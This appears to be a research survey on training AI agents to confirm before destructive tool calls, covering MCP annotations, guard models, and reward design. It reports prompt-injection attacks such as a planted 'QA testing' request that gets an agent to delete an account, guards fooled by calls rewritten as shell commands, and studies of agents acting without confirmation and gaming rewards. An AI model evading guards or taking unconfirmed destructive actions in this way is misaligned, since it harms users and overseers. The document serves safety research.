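OpenAI blocks a submission unless every tool has explicit values for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, with a written justification for each value. The justification can't override the hint, so a developer who describes a tool as "functionally read-only" when the server marks it otherwise has to correct the server and have it scanned again. OpenAI may also review a submission by automated scan or by hand, and its *Plugins* documentation lists incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer quotes a rejection notice saying that some hints didn't seem to match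 what the tool did.

Anthropic's directory policy also requires developers to provide all annotations that apply, in particular the title, `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. Anthropic's Q&A page *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations.

Anthropic's checklist also bars any single tool from handling both safe requests, such as fetching a record, and unsafe ones, such as deleting it. Developers have to split such a tool into a read-only tool and one or more tools that write, which makes fixed hints more useful.

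Anthropic automatically scans every submission for compliance with the policy, and a server that passes normally appears as a "Community" connector. Reviewers run a functional test of each tool only for "Verified" listings, which Anthropic selects from those it considers most useful. A Community connector can therefore have all the required hints even if no one at Anthropic has watched its tools run.

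Neither directory covers every server an agent may use, since both companies also let users connect unlisted ones. A guard could accept reassuring hints from listed servers and use the defaults for all others, but it would then interrupt users often.

Even a reviewed label can go out of date. OpenAI regularly fetches each listed server's tool definitions and holds back a changed definition until it passes automated checks. But it stores only the definition, and calls go to the developer's live server. A developer can change the code behind a tool without submitting anything new, as long as the change is consistent with the published definition. If a tool began to delete files but kept its read-only hint, comparing definitions would not reveal the change.

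## Does caution learned on familiar tools carry over to new ones?

A rule can match a tool created after the rule was written, if the tool is labeled correctly. But a penalty shapes an agent only during training. If `purge_archive` is added after training, the agent will ask for confirmation only if it formed a habit of asking when it used other tools. An agent may therefore be careless with a new tool that its training rules match, or careful with a tool that no rule matches.

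Suppose the file assistant trains under the class rule against destroying anything without confirmation, and `delete_file` is the only destructive tool in its sandbox. Several habits would earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour with two later tools, `purge_archive` and the harmless `delete_filter`, which clears a search filter.

| Habit the agent might learn | `delete_file` | `purge_archive` | `delete_filter` |
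|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before using `delete_file` | Asks | Empties the folder | Doesn't ask |
| Ask if the name contains "delete" | Asks | Empties the folder | Asks needlessly |
| Ask before destroying anything | Asks | Asks | Doesn't ask |

The reward can favour the third habit only if the sandbox contains tools on which the habits differ.

The evidence on whether caution carries over to new tools comes from studies of run-time guards, supervised training, and reinforcement learning with checklists or a model as judge. None of the studies below trained an agent by reinforcement learning under a class rule and then counted how often it called new tools without confirmation.

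### The same call in a different form

A rule can miss even a familiar action when the agent performs it with a different tool. For example, a rule about `delete_file` doesn't match if the file assistant deletes a file through a shell tool such as `execute_bash`.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested whether guards based on language models have a similar weakness. They took 1,220 recorded agent steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, and 718 from AgentHarm, in which the user's request may itself be malicious. A program rewrote each proposed call from JSON, a structured format, as a line of Python and as a shell command, then parsed each new version to check that the tool and arguments hadn't changed. The user's request, the history and the safety label stayed the same.

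The researchers gave these versions to eleven guards. The table shows how often some of them blocked harmless AgentDojo actions.

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in JSON form | Change in shell form (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +30 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +27 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 |

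The first five are specialised guards, trained to judge agents' actions. Four of them flagged actions much more often when the actions were written as shell commands, while the general-purpose models barely changed. TS-Guard caught somewhat more unsafe actions in shell form, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe actions, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Writing the call in Python had a smaller effect, raising TS-Guard's false alarm rate by about 5 points.

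StepGuard was as stable as the general-purpose models, even though it was also trained on JSON calls. Its training data contrasted different actions in the same context. This may have helped, but five specialised guards are too few to tell. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole rollouts or plans, and they were already inaccurate on single steps in JSON form.

A parser of about forty lines can turn these particular commands back into JSON and remove the effect completely. In training, the same parser could restore the tool name or class that a rule needs, but it wouldn't work on arbitrary code.

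The experiment changed how the agent wrote its calls but kept the tools the same, so it didn't test new tools. It does show that a guard's accuracy on familiar calls can be a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. If designers used one of the unstable guards to compute a reward, the agent would lose reward for harmless actions just because it wrote them as shell commands.

Most guards that read the agent's explanation of its action changed some verdicts when the researchers deleted the explanation. An agent trained against such a guard might learn to write reassuring explanations.

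### From an office to a shop

*Small agents should know what their tools do* tested whether an agent's own habits carry over to new tools. The researchers trained small models in the office part of EffectWorld, which has 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and task lists. The models learned from worked examples of 2,988 tasks, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. In the office examples, the agent always proposed any destructive action to the user and waited for confirmation before carrying it out.

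The test took place in an online shop with 17 tools for searching products, editing a cart, and placing, cancelling or refunding orders. None of these tools shared a name or an argument with the office tools, and no training example came from the shop. The rules were the same in both settings. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, told the model to confirm before any irreversible action. A simulated user confirmed every proposal it recognised, so the only downside of asking was an extra turn.

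The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept its original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights. On the office tasks where the untrained model had made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls, the model with the first adapter made none and completed over 99% of the tasks.

In the shop, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, while the model with the first adapter made 37. Training on the public examples had also made this model prone to refusing ordinary requests, so the researchers removed the examples responsible and trained a second adapter, with which the model made 24 unconfirmed destructive calls. The models with adapters completed 79% and 83% of the shop tasks, compared with 74% for the untrained model, so they had carried over much of their skill with tools but less of their caution.

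The problem is clearest in purchases. The untrained model succeeded in 75% of purchase tasks, where success required confirmation before payment. The adapters trained on worked examples succeeded in 21% to 39%, and each paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks. In one case, the agent made a correct, confirmed purchase, then placed the order twice more after the user was dissatisfied with the wording of its answer.

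Some caution did carry over. The second adapter succeeded in 86% of the tasks that involved refunding a delivered order, an action that also required confirmation. An average over all the new tools would hide the difference between refunds and purchases.

Another test suggests that the new tools caused more of the trouble than the new tasks. The researchers gave the models eight unfamiliar kinds of office task and added six irrelevant tools as distractors. The adapters broke the safety rules in fewer than 1 in 100 of these tasks, compared with about 15 violations per 100 tasks for the untrained model. They made other mistakes, such as inviting the wrong one of two contacts with the same first name, but usually asked before taking destructive actions.

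Three other small models showed the same pattern in the shop. Unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 1 to 45 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 2 to 6 for Phi-4-mini, and from 2 to 39 for Falcon3-3B. These increases are harder to interpret because, before training, the models completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, so they had few chances to pay without asking. Qwen3-4B could already buy things before training, so greater competence explains less of its increase.

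### Did the habit attach to names?

The researchers think this happened because the adapters learned to ask before using particular tools. The model's input included each tool's name, description and arguments, but not the label that marked it as destructive.

They therefore trained another adapter with each tool's effect written into its description, in the style of MCP annotations. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples to discourage the model from relying on names. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, too small a drop to rule out chance. Purchases made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, about five more of the 28 tasks.

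This is weak support for the explanation, because the adapter combined two changes and we can't tell which one helped. The researchers concluded that two sets of alternative names, used in a third of the examples, were not enough. They proposed renaming every tool in every example or adding another training domain.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) have already used a more thorough version of the renaming in *Hammer*, to get models to choose tools by reading their descriptions. During training, they replaced the names of functions and arguments with random strings and changed the correct answers to match. They also randomised the default values of arguments and stated them in the descriptions. For the file assistant, `delete_file` might become `qz7_wk` but would still be described as permanently removing a file.

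When Lin and colleagues hid the names in a test, the accuracy of an existing model fell sharply, while their own model's fell much less. Replacing names in more of the training examples slowed learning on the benchmark used for training but gave better results on a different one. These tests measured whether the model called the right function with the right arguments, not whether it asked before taking a damaging action.

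The same trick would be easy to use with a class-based reward. The sandbox could rename its tools at the start of each task, and the class rule would still match because each tool would keep its class label. To avoid the penalty, the agent would have to work out from the descriptions which tools are destructive, so the descriptions would need to be accurate.

### More training, less asking

Two other adapters show that training a model in one kind of restraint can weaken another. The table compares all the versions of Qwen3-4B discussed here on the 547 shop tasks.

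| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 7 |
| First adapter | 79% | 37 |
| Second adapter, trained on cleaned data | 83% | 24 |
| Effects shown and some tools renamed | 84% | 19 |
| Taught to decline when the needed tool is missing | 78% | 42 |
| Taught to decline when the tools on offer don't fit | 74% | 64 |
| Second adapter with preference training | 67% | 5 |

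The adapter that made 64 unconfirmed calls had learned from 1,500 examples in which the available tools were related to the request but couldn't fulfil it. It got better at recognising such requests, but in the shop its success rate on refunds fell from 86% to 5% because it issued them without asking for confirmation. The researchers suggest that the examples improved its choice between calling a tool and declining, at the expense of the middle option of asking first.

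An agent may break few safety rules because it rarely uses its tools, rather than because it is cautious. After Falcon3-3B learned to decline if a tool was missing, it stopped breaking the shop's safety rules, but it also made only about one call to the shop's tools per 100 tasks, and its success rate halved. A test of whether caution carries over should report how many tasks the agent completed and how often it asked, as well as the number of violations.

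### What the shop says about reinforcement learning

The adapters learned by imitating worked examples, so they never lost reward during training for paying without asking. An agent trained with a rule-based reward would lose reward for this if its sandbox contained a shop. The researchers propose reinforcement learning as future work, with EffectWorld's automatic checker as the reward.

Preference training, used for the second adapter, is closer to a penalty. The researchers showed the adapter pairs of possible next turns in the same conversation and trained it to prefer the good one. In some pairs, the bad turn carried out a destructive action where the good turn asked for confirmation. All of those pairs used office tools, yet unconfirmed calls in the shop fell to 5, compared with 24 for a control that received the same amount of further training on good examples alone.

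The improvement came with a large loss in task completion, since the model completed 67% of the shop tasks and the control completed 84%. The result also comes from only one training run. Another method of training against the bad turns produced 16 unconfirmed calls in one run and 53 in a repeat with a different random seed, so a difference between 5 and 24 could be partly luck.

Loye and colleagues compared imitation and reinforcement learning more directly. They measured Qwen3-8B's average risk over four safety benchmarks, including InjecAgent, which plants malicious instructions in the results of tool calls. They also measured its accuracy on a public test of ordinary tool use.

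| Training method | Average risk | Attacks that succeeded on InjecAgent | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 5.5% | 83.7% |
| Imitation of safe rollouts | 39.1% | 21.9% | 57.6% |
| Preference training | 37.6% | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, general rules | 24.2% | 2.3% | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, task checklists | 15.9% | 0.1% | 79.5% |

Imitation lowered the average risk but made the agent four times as likely to follow planted instructions. The other two models in the study also became more vulnerable to such instructions after imitation. Both kinds of reinforcement learning did better than imitation on every measure in the table. An agent trained with a reward may therefore do better than a poor result from supervised training, such as EffectWorld's, would suggest.

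But the methods also differed in their data. Imitation used safe rollouts from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, while reinforcement learning trained agents on their own attempts. The training tools came from existing benchmarks and datasets, so some may also appear in the tests. The comparison shows that the benefits of reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks, but not necessarily to new tools.

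Reinforcement learning could also tie an agent's caution to tool names, but it might preserve more of the model's original caution because it reinforces the model's own attempts instead of training it to copy someone else's examples. The untrained Qwen3-4B usually asked before buying, but nobody has tested whether it would still ask after training with a reward that covered only office tools.

### Reinforcement learning tested on other benchmarks

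In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents with reinforcement learning and tested them on benchmarks kept out of training. Their method, MOSAIC, gives the agent an optional safety check before each action and a tool, `refuse_unsafe_task`, that ends the task with a stated reason.

The reward came from a model acting as judge, not from written rules. For each task, the agent made four attempts, and the judge compared every pair of attempts to decide which was safer and more appropriate. The main part of an attempt's reward was

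$$R(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j)$$

where $P(\tau_i, \tau_j)$ is 1 if the judge preferred attempt $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The best possible score was therefore 3. Smaller terms rewarded well-formed output and penalised long turns. GRPO then compared the four rewards in the usual way.

Training used Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. The tests included AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant instructions in the user's request or in tool results. Each table cell shows the figures before and after training.

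| Model | Harm score on AgentHarm | Attacks that succeeded, planted in the request | Attacks that succeeded, planted in tool results | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.02 → 0.03 | 31% → 26% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

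The reward made the three Qwen models, which had been permissive, harder to attack. The same reward made Phi-4 easier to attack, but Phi-4 had started out overcautious, refusing 43% of the harmless tasks on AgentHarm, and training cut this to 19%.

When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B six more times, its harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15, always below the untrained model's 0.18. But for each kind of planted instruction, one of the six trained models did slightly worse than the untrained model.

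The tools in the test benchmarks differed substantially from those in training, according to the researchers, but so did the tasks, environments and attacks. No test kept the task the same and changed only the tools, so the results can't show how much the new tools mattered.

The `refuse_unsafe_task` tool was also available in both training and these tests, so an agent could improve by learning when to call it. An agent can often recognise a malicious request without knowing what the other tools do. But when the request is innocent, the file assistant has to realise that `purge_archive` destroys files to know it should ask before calling it. The judge's instructions covered when to refuse and when to complete a task, but didn't mention asking for confirmation.

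A privacy test gives somewhat better evidence that caution carries over, because the agent had to help without revealing too much. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark in a domain not covered in training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases after training, down from 32%. Its helpfulness rose slightly, so it hadn't simply stopped answering. Phi-4's leaks also fell, from 38% to 32%, but mostly because it became less helpful.

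The optional safety check seems to contribute to at least some of this caution. Qwen2.5-7B trained without it refused 59% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks instead of 87%, well below all of the repeated runs. A habit of stopping to think about consequences has no obvious tie to a tool's name, so it might carry over to new tools better than a habit of asking before particular calls.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) found stronger carry-over in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, where they trained an add-on to an otherwise unchanged model. The add-on learned from one tool domain and kept the success rate of attacks below 7% in eight others. However, this was also a test of harmful requests.

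### Can safe action be trained into a model at all?

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that it can't, because the harm of an action depends on whether the authority it uses goes beyond the authority the user granted. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is what the user granted, the agent oversteps when

$$\text{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

The paper assumes that $A$ isn't in the text the model reads. If so, training can teach only surface signs of danger, such as suspicious wording, and the paper concludes that action safety "cannot be installed in weights". The heading of its formal claim is milder, describing safe action as "hard to learn", but the text below it repeats that no such training can succeed.

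The paper draws its evidence from three earlier studies. In one example, a web page or document that the agent reads contains a request to demonstrate account deletion as part of "QA testing". An untrained model refused, but a model trained to reject planted instructions deleted the account. The trained model complied with 78% of such attacks because they contained none of the words it had learned to associate with danger. EffectWorld's adapters may have failed for a similar reason, if they associated danger with the names of office tools.

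Another of the studies suggests why an agent may be especially likely to use a new tool. Tools with broad powers often need fewer arguments than narrow ones, so they are easier to call. The file assistant has to give `delete_file` a path for every draft, but it can call `purge_archive` once. In that study, even undefended frontier models used only the minimum authority they needed in fewer than 15% of requests.

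If $A$ really is missing from the text, part of the argument is hard to escape. Suppose two users send identical requests to clear out old backups, but only one of them has the right to delete them. The agent reads the same text both times, so it deletes with the same probability $p$. It wrongly holds back with one user with probability $1-p$ and wrongly deletes with the other with probability $p$. Its average error rate is

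$$\frac{(1-p) + p}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever training does to $p$. But the agent could also ask. If it asks with probability $q$ and gets a truthful answer, the error rate falls to $(1-q)/2$. Training can therefore reduce the harm even when the text leaves out the user's authority, provided that someone is there to answer and doesn't mind being asked.

In EffectWorld, the models could tell from the text whether they had authority to act, because the system prompt required confirmation and the user's "yes" appeared in the conversation. They learned to wait for that "yes" almost perfectly with office tools, which contradicts a strict reading of the paper's claim. The same instruction and "yes" were available in the shop, so the failure there was a failure to generalise. More varied training tools could in principle fix that.

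MOSAIC's results also count against the strict claim, because training made the Qwen models less likely to follow planted instructions on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. Phi-4's results and the adapters that paid without asking support another claim in the paper, that safety training can make a model less safe.

The paper recommends enforcing limits outside the model by checking every call against what the user has authorised. That is sensible for a new tool, because the agent's habits are least reliable there. The paper also treats this enforcement as a reason to remove safety training from the model. That is harder to justify, because the check would then be the only protection, and a wrong label on `purge_archive` would be enough to let the call through.

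## What should the reward do when a call matches no rule?

Every set of rules leaves some calls unmatched, and the reward still has to give those calls a value. The simplest choice is zero, meaning no penalty. A designer could instead penalise the call as if it belonged to the most dangerous class, have a model judge it, reward the agent for requesting confirmation, or penalise any changes the call made in the sandbox.

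Suppose the file assistant gets two tools that match no rule, `purge_archive` and the harmless `list_archive`. In one task, the user wants three old drafts removed from an archive that also holds a signed contract. In another, the user only wants a list of the files. Every rollout below earns a task score of 1. The penalty is 2, and the bonus for asking is 0.5.

| Default for unmatched calls | Purges everything without asking | Asks, then removes only the drafts | Lists the files without asking | Asks, then lists the files |
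|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most dangerous class | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Model judge, if it is right | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus for asking | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Penalty per file lost against the user's wishes | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of these defaults, only the judge and the penalty for lost files score the purge differently from the listing, and both need information a designer may not have. Nobody seems to have compared the defaults in a single training experiment. The evidence comes from approval prompts, run-time guards, small grid worlds and a few studies of reinforcement learning.

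### No penalty

If the default reward is zero, training reinforces unlisted harm whenever that harm helps finish the task. It also reduces the agent's initial caution. The untrained agents that Dong and colleagues studied sometimes checked for hazards before acting, but those checks faded during GRPO training even though the reward penalised harm. With no penalty, training gives the agent even less incentive to keep checking.

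In a chemistry experiment in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), the reward gave a 7-billion-parameter model credit for making the tool calls that a question needed but did not penalize extra ones. The model ended up making 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions needed 3.15. About half were repeats, and in 97% of episodes the model reached its call limit without answering. Adding a penalty for extra calls brought the number back to about three. The extra calls were wasteful rather than dangerous, but the reward gave the model no reason to avoid them, just as the file assistant's reward gives it no reason to avoid an unlisted purge.

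### Treating the call as dangerous

The opposite default comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", a principle they called fail-safe defaults and credited to E. Glaser. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone accidentally left off a list of permitted users soon complains, whereas someone accidentally left off a list of excluded users keeps access, and nothing seems wrong in normal use. MCP's cautious defaults for missing hints follow the same principle.

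The reward should penalise every unmatched call that the user hasn't confirmed. The agent then loses reward for not asking first, even when the call turns out to be harmless. This should help with the problem Dong and colleagues found, where harm was too rare to influence training.

But the argument about noticing mistakes only partly applies here. A user locked out of a file complains, but a simulated user in a sandbox will keep confirming requests to list a folder without objecting. Wrong penalties on harmless calls can therefore go unnoticed until real users try the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles also include "psychological acceptability", meaning that people should be able to use a protection mechanism correctly as a matter of routine. Needless questions work against this because users may start approving requests without reading them.

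The guard in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the drawbacks. Before a call that changes something, the guard uses hand-written relations for each tool to look for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence, or if the sequence's weakest step scores below 0.8. By default, it therefore blocks any change made with a tool that has no known way to undo it.

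The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. With the guard, average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on shop tasks. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented. The guard replaced each blocked call with a fixed refusal, which probably lowered task reward more than asking the user a question would have.

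### When is the penalty worth its cost?

Let $p$ be the chance that an unmatched call is harmful, $H$ the harm it does if so, and $C$ the cost of needless caution when it isn't. A penalty that makes the agent ask first is worth having if

$$pH > (1-p)\,C \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If one harmful call is as bad as 40 needless questions, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%.

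Suppose the file assistant makes 1,000 calls without confirmation, and 50 of them are harmful. The table shows how the default changes as the rules improve, with $H = 40$ and $C = 1$.

| State of the rules | Harmful calls unmatched | Harmless calls unmatched | Chance of harm, $p$ | Total harm | Total cost of caution | Penalise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50 | 950 | 5.0% | 2,000 | 950 | Yes |
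| Catch half the harmful calls | 25 | 950 | 2.6% | 1,000 | 950 | Yes, just |
| Catch 90% of the harmful calls | 5 | 950 | 0.5% | 200 | 950 | No |
| Also clear 900 harmless calls as safe | 5 | 50 | 9.1% | 200 | 50 | Yes |

As rules catch more harmful calls, the remaining unmatched calls become safer, so the default should become more lenient. Rules that recognise harmless calls, such as one that clears read-only tools, have the opposite effect. They remove calls the agent has no need to ask about, leaving a small group that is more likely to be harmful and so better suited to a strict default. A designer who wants a strict default without too many needless questions should therefore write rules for harmless calls as well as harmful ones.

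One average for all unmatched calls also hides large differences between tools. A new payment tool with a 1% chance of causing a harm of 400 passes the test, because its expected harm is 4, against 0.99. A new search tool with a 0.1% chance of causing a harm of 40 fails, because its expected harm is 0.04, against almost 1. It makes sense to apply the test separately to each group of tools when there is any basis for grouping them.

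Other papers use similar rules. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent proceeds only if its expected loss is no greater than the loss from abstaining. It must also keep the chance of a large loss under a separate limit, which guards against rare disasters that barely change the average. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses separate penalties for asking a question, interrupting someone, privacy, and wrong execution.

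*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out how many of an agent's actions a person should review. If errors don't spread, the person should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors in unreviewed actions lead to further errors, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm per action is below that cost. In one example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best choice is to review about a fifth of the actions.

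The rule for unmatched calls assumes that asking the user prevents the harm. If users stop only a share $v$ of the harmful calls they are asked about, the left side shrinks to $pvH$. With $v = 0.5$, the second row of the table becomes 500 against 950, and the penalty is no longer worthwhile. Users probably stop a smaller share as the number of questions grows, so a strict default can reduce its own benefit.

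### How large is the trade-off with real tools?

Yao and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in published software by checking whether a person has to approve a destructive call under default settings. Their results concern approval prompts, not training rewards, but the two kinds of error are the same: harmful calls that go through without a prompt, and prompts for harmless calls.

The researchers started with 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official MCP registry. Of these, 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They sampled the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A program analyzed the code without running it, found 16,711 tools, and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. After setting aside 100 tools they had used to develop the program, the researchers drew 366 flagged tools for closer study.

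A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models labelled each tool separately and agreed on 89% of them, and a third model settled the rest, which gave 269 destructive tools. People checked 56 tools and agreed with the models on 51. In the other five cases, the models had called an action destructive, such as renaming a project, but people judged it reversible or harmless. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the destructive tools.

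The researchers chose 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 kits for building agents. An AI coding agent read each host's source code to trace what happens to an ordinary tool call in a default setup. A second agent, from a different company, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same outcome for each. Sixteen of the 25 applications had no approval step.

Finally, they paired each destructive tool with each host. The table gives the results for the 25 applications, including two hypothetical changes. "Harmless" means the program flagged the tool but the models judged it not destructive.

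| Default | Destructive pairs that run without approval | Destructive pairs that end in refusal | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Application asks unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Server refuses unless a person has answered it | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

If the application asks the user about every tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive, most of the gap closes, but the application also asks in more than four-fifths of harmless pairs. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools wrongly annotated as read-only or non-destructive. If servers instead refused calls until the user approved them, no destructive call would run without approval, but most destructive calls would not run at all, because most applications don't pass a server's question on to the user.

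These percentages can go into the decision rule. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools, or 21%, were destructive. If an agent called all tools equally often, the stricter default would add questions about roughly 12 destructive calls and 40 harmless ones in every 100 calls. If every unapproved destructive call did harm, the stricter default would be worthwhile as long as one harm was worse than 3.4 needless questions.

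But users want most of the deletions and messages that their agents carry out. If only one destructive call in 100 is unwanted, the harm has to be about 440 times as bad as a needless question for asking first to be worthwhile. Losing a company's only backup is that bad, but losing an old draft may not be. The estimate is rough, partly because the figures for harmless tools cover only those that the program flagged as suspicious.

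In the same 40 repositories, a simple detector failed to flag 265 of the 319 destructive tools, or 83%. It flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send", if its annotations or description warned of permanent effects, or if its code asked for confirmation. The detector never found 131 of the destructive tools, often because the code created tools through wrappers or from tables. A reward wouldn't have that problem, because the tools in a training environment are known. But the detector also failed to flag 134 of the 188 destructive tools it did find, or 71%. If a reward relied on the same signs, its default for unmatched calls would apply to most of the destructive tools.

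### Passing the call to a judge

A model judge could avoid many of the needless penalties. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people supervise a web agent, uses one in its run-time guard. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, scrolling never does, and a language model decides whether clicking a button does.

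A reward could use the same division, with written rules for the clear cases and a judge for unmatched calls. Agarwal and colleagues went further and had a judge compare whole attempts, so their training needed no safety labels for individual steps. Limiting the judge to unmatched calls takes less compute and gives the agent fewer chances to exploit the judge's mistakes, though some remain.

Asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict would also be sensible. The reward could then differ between a 3% chance of deleting a backup and a 3% chance of misnaming a file, which a judge answering "safe" or "unsafe" would probably treat alike.

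### Paying the agent to ask

A bonus for asking is the easiest default to exploit. In the opening table, the agent earns more by asking before it lists a folder than by just listing it. If the bonus applies to every question, asking three times earns even more. *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to question patients, warns of agents that collect reward through repetitive but safe questions. The researchers saw a related failure early in training, when the model repeated sympathetic remarks to raise its empathy score.

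The reward can depend on what the question achieves. *AgentAsk* (2025) trains a model to decide when one agent should ask another for clarification, and rewards a question only if it removes uncertainty later in the task. For the file assistant, a simpler solution is to cancel the penalty for an unmatched call once the user has confirmed the call, so that the agent gains nothing from a second question.

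### Penalising what changed: relative reachability

The last default ignores the call and looks at its effects. Before language-model agents, researchers tried to give reinforcement-learning agents a general reluctance to disrupt their surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the task reward at every step:

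$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

- $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.
- $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows, and $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with.
- $d$ measures how far the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts.

An obvious measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

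$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; B_i - C_i\big)$$

$N$ is the number of possible states. $B_i$ measures how reachable state $i$ is from the baseline, and $C_i$ measures how reachable it is from the current state. In the simplest version, each measure is 1 if the agent can reach the state and 0 if it can't.

A folder with three drafts has eight possible states, since each draft is either present or gone. The agent can reach all eight from the full folder. After it permanently deletes one draft, it can reach only the four states without that draft, so the penalty is 4/8. After it deletes all three, it can reach only the empty folder, so the penalty is 7/8. If a tool can restore the drafts from a backup, all eight states stay reachable and the penalty is 0. The penalty requires no rule about deletion, and `purge_archive` would get the same penalty as three calls to `delete_file`.

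The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in tiny grid worlds with a simple learning algorithm:

- **The starting state.** In a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any departure from the start took the dish off the belt.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under several versions of the penalty the agent collected its reward and put the vase back to break.
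- **What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action.** This baseline, with an adjustment for delayed effects, avoided both problems.

In a third environment, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Relative reachability led it to take a slightly longer route that kept the box out of a corner. It never took that route under the measure based only on getting back to the baseline.

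The exact method compares all pairs of states and needs a simulator to predict what inaction would have led to. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that it isn't tractable beyond grid worlds. A folder of 50 files, each present or gone, has about a quadrillion states. The penalty also applies to changes the user asked for, so $\beta$ has to be small enough for the task reward to outweigh it. The penalty also barely distinguishes leaks from harmless emails, because an email with the payroll file attached is no harder to unsend than a harmless one.

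### Learning which actions can't be undone

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn and colleagues, avoids listing the states. An action's degree of reversibility is the chance of getting back to the state before it, under the best possible behaviour afterwards:

$$\phi(s, a) = \sup_{\pi} P_\pi(\text{return to } s \mid s, a)$$

Here $\pi$ is a way of behaving. Computing this directly is hard, so the method estimates it from the order of events. Recordings may show many intact vases followed by broken ones, but never the reverse. A network learns to guess which of two observations came first, which needs no labels. The estimate is then

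$$\bar\phi_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\psi_\pi(s', s)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to, and $\psi_\pi(s', s)$ is the chance that $s$ comes later than $s'$ when both occur in a recording. For the broken vase it is 0. For two rooms that an agent keeps walking between, it is about a half.

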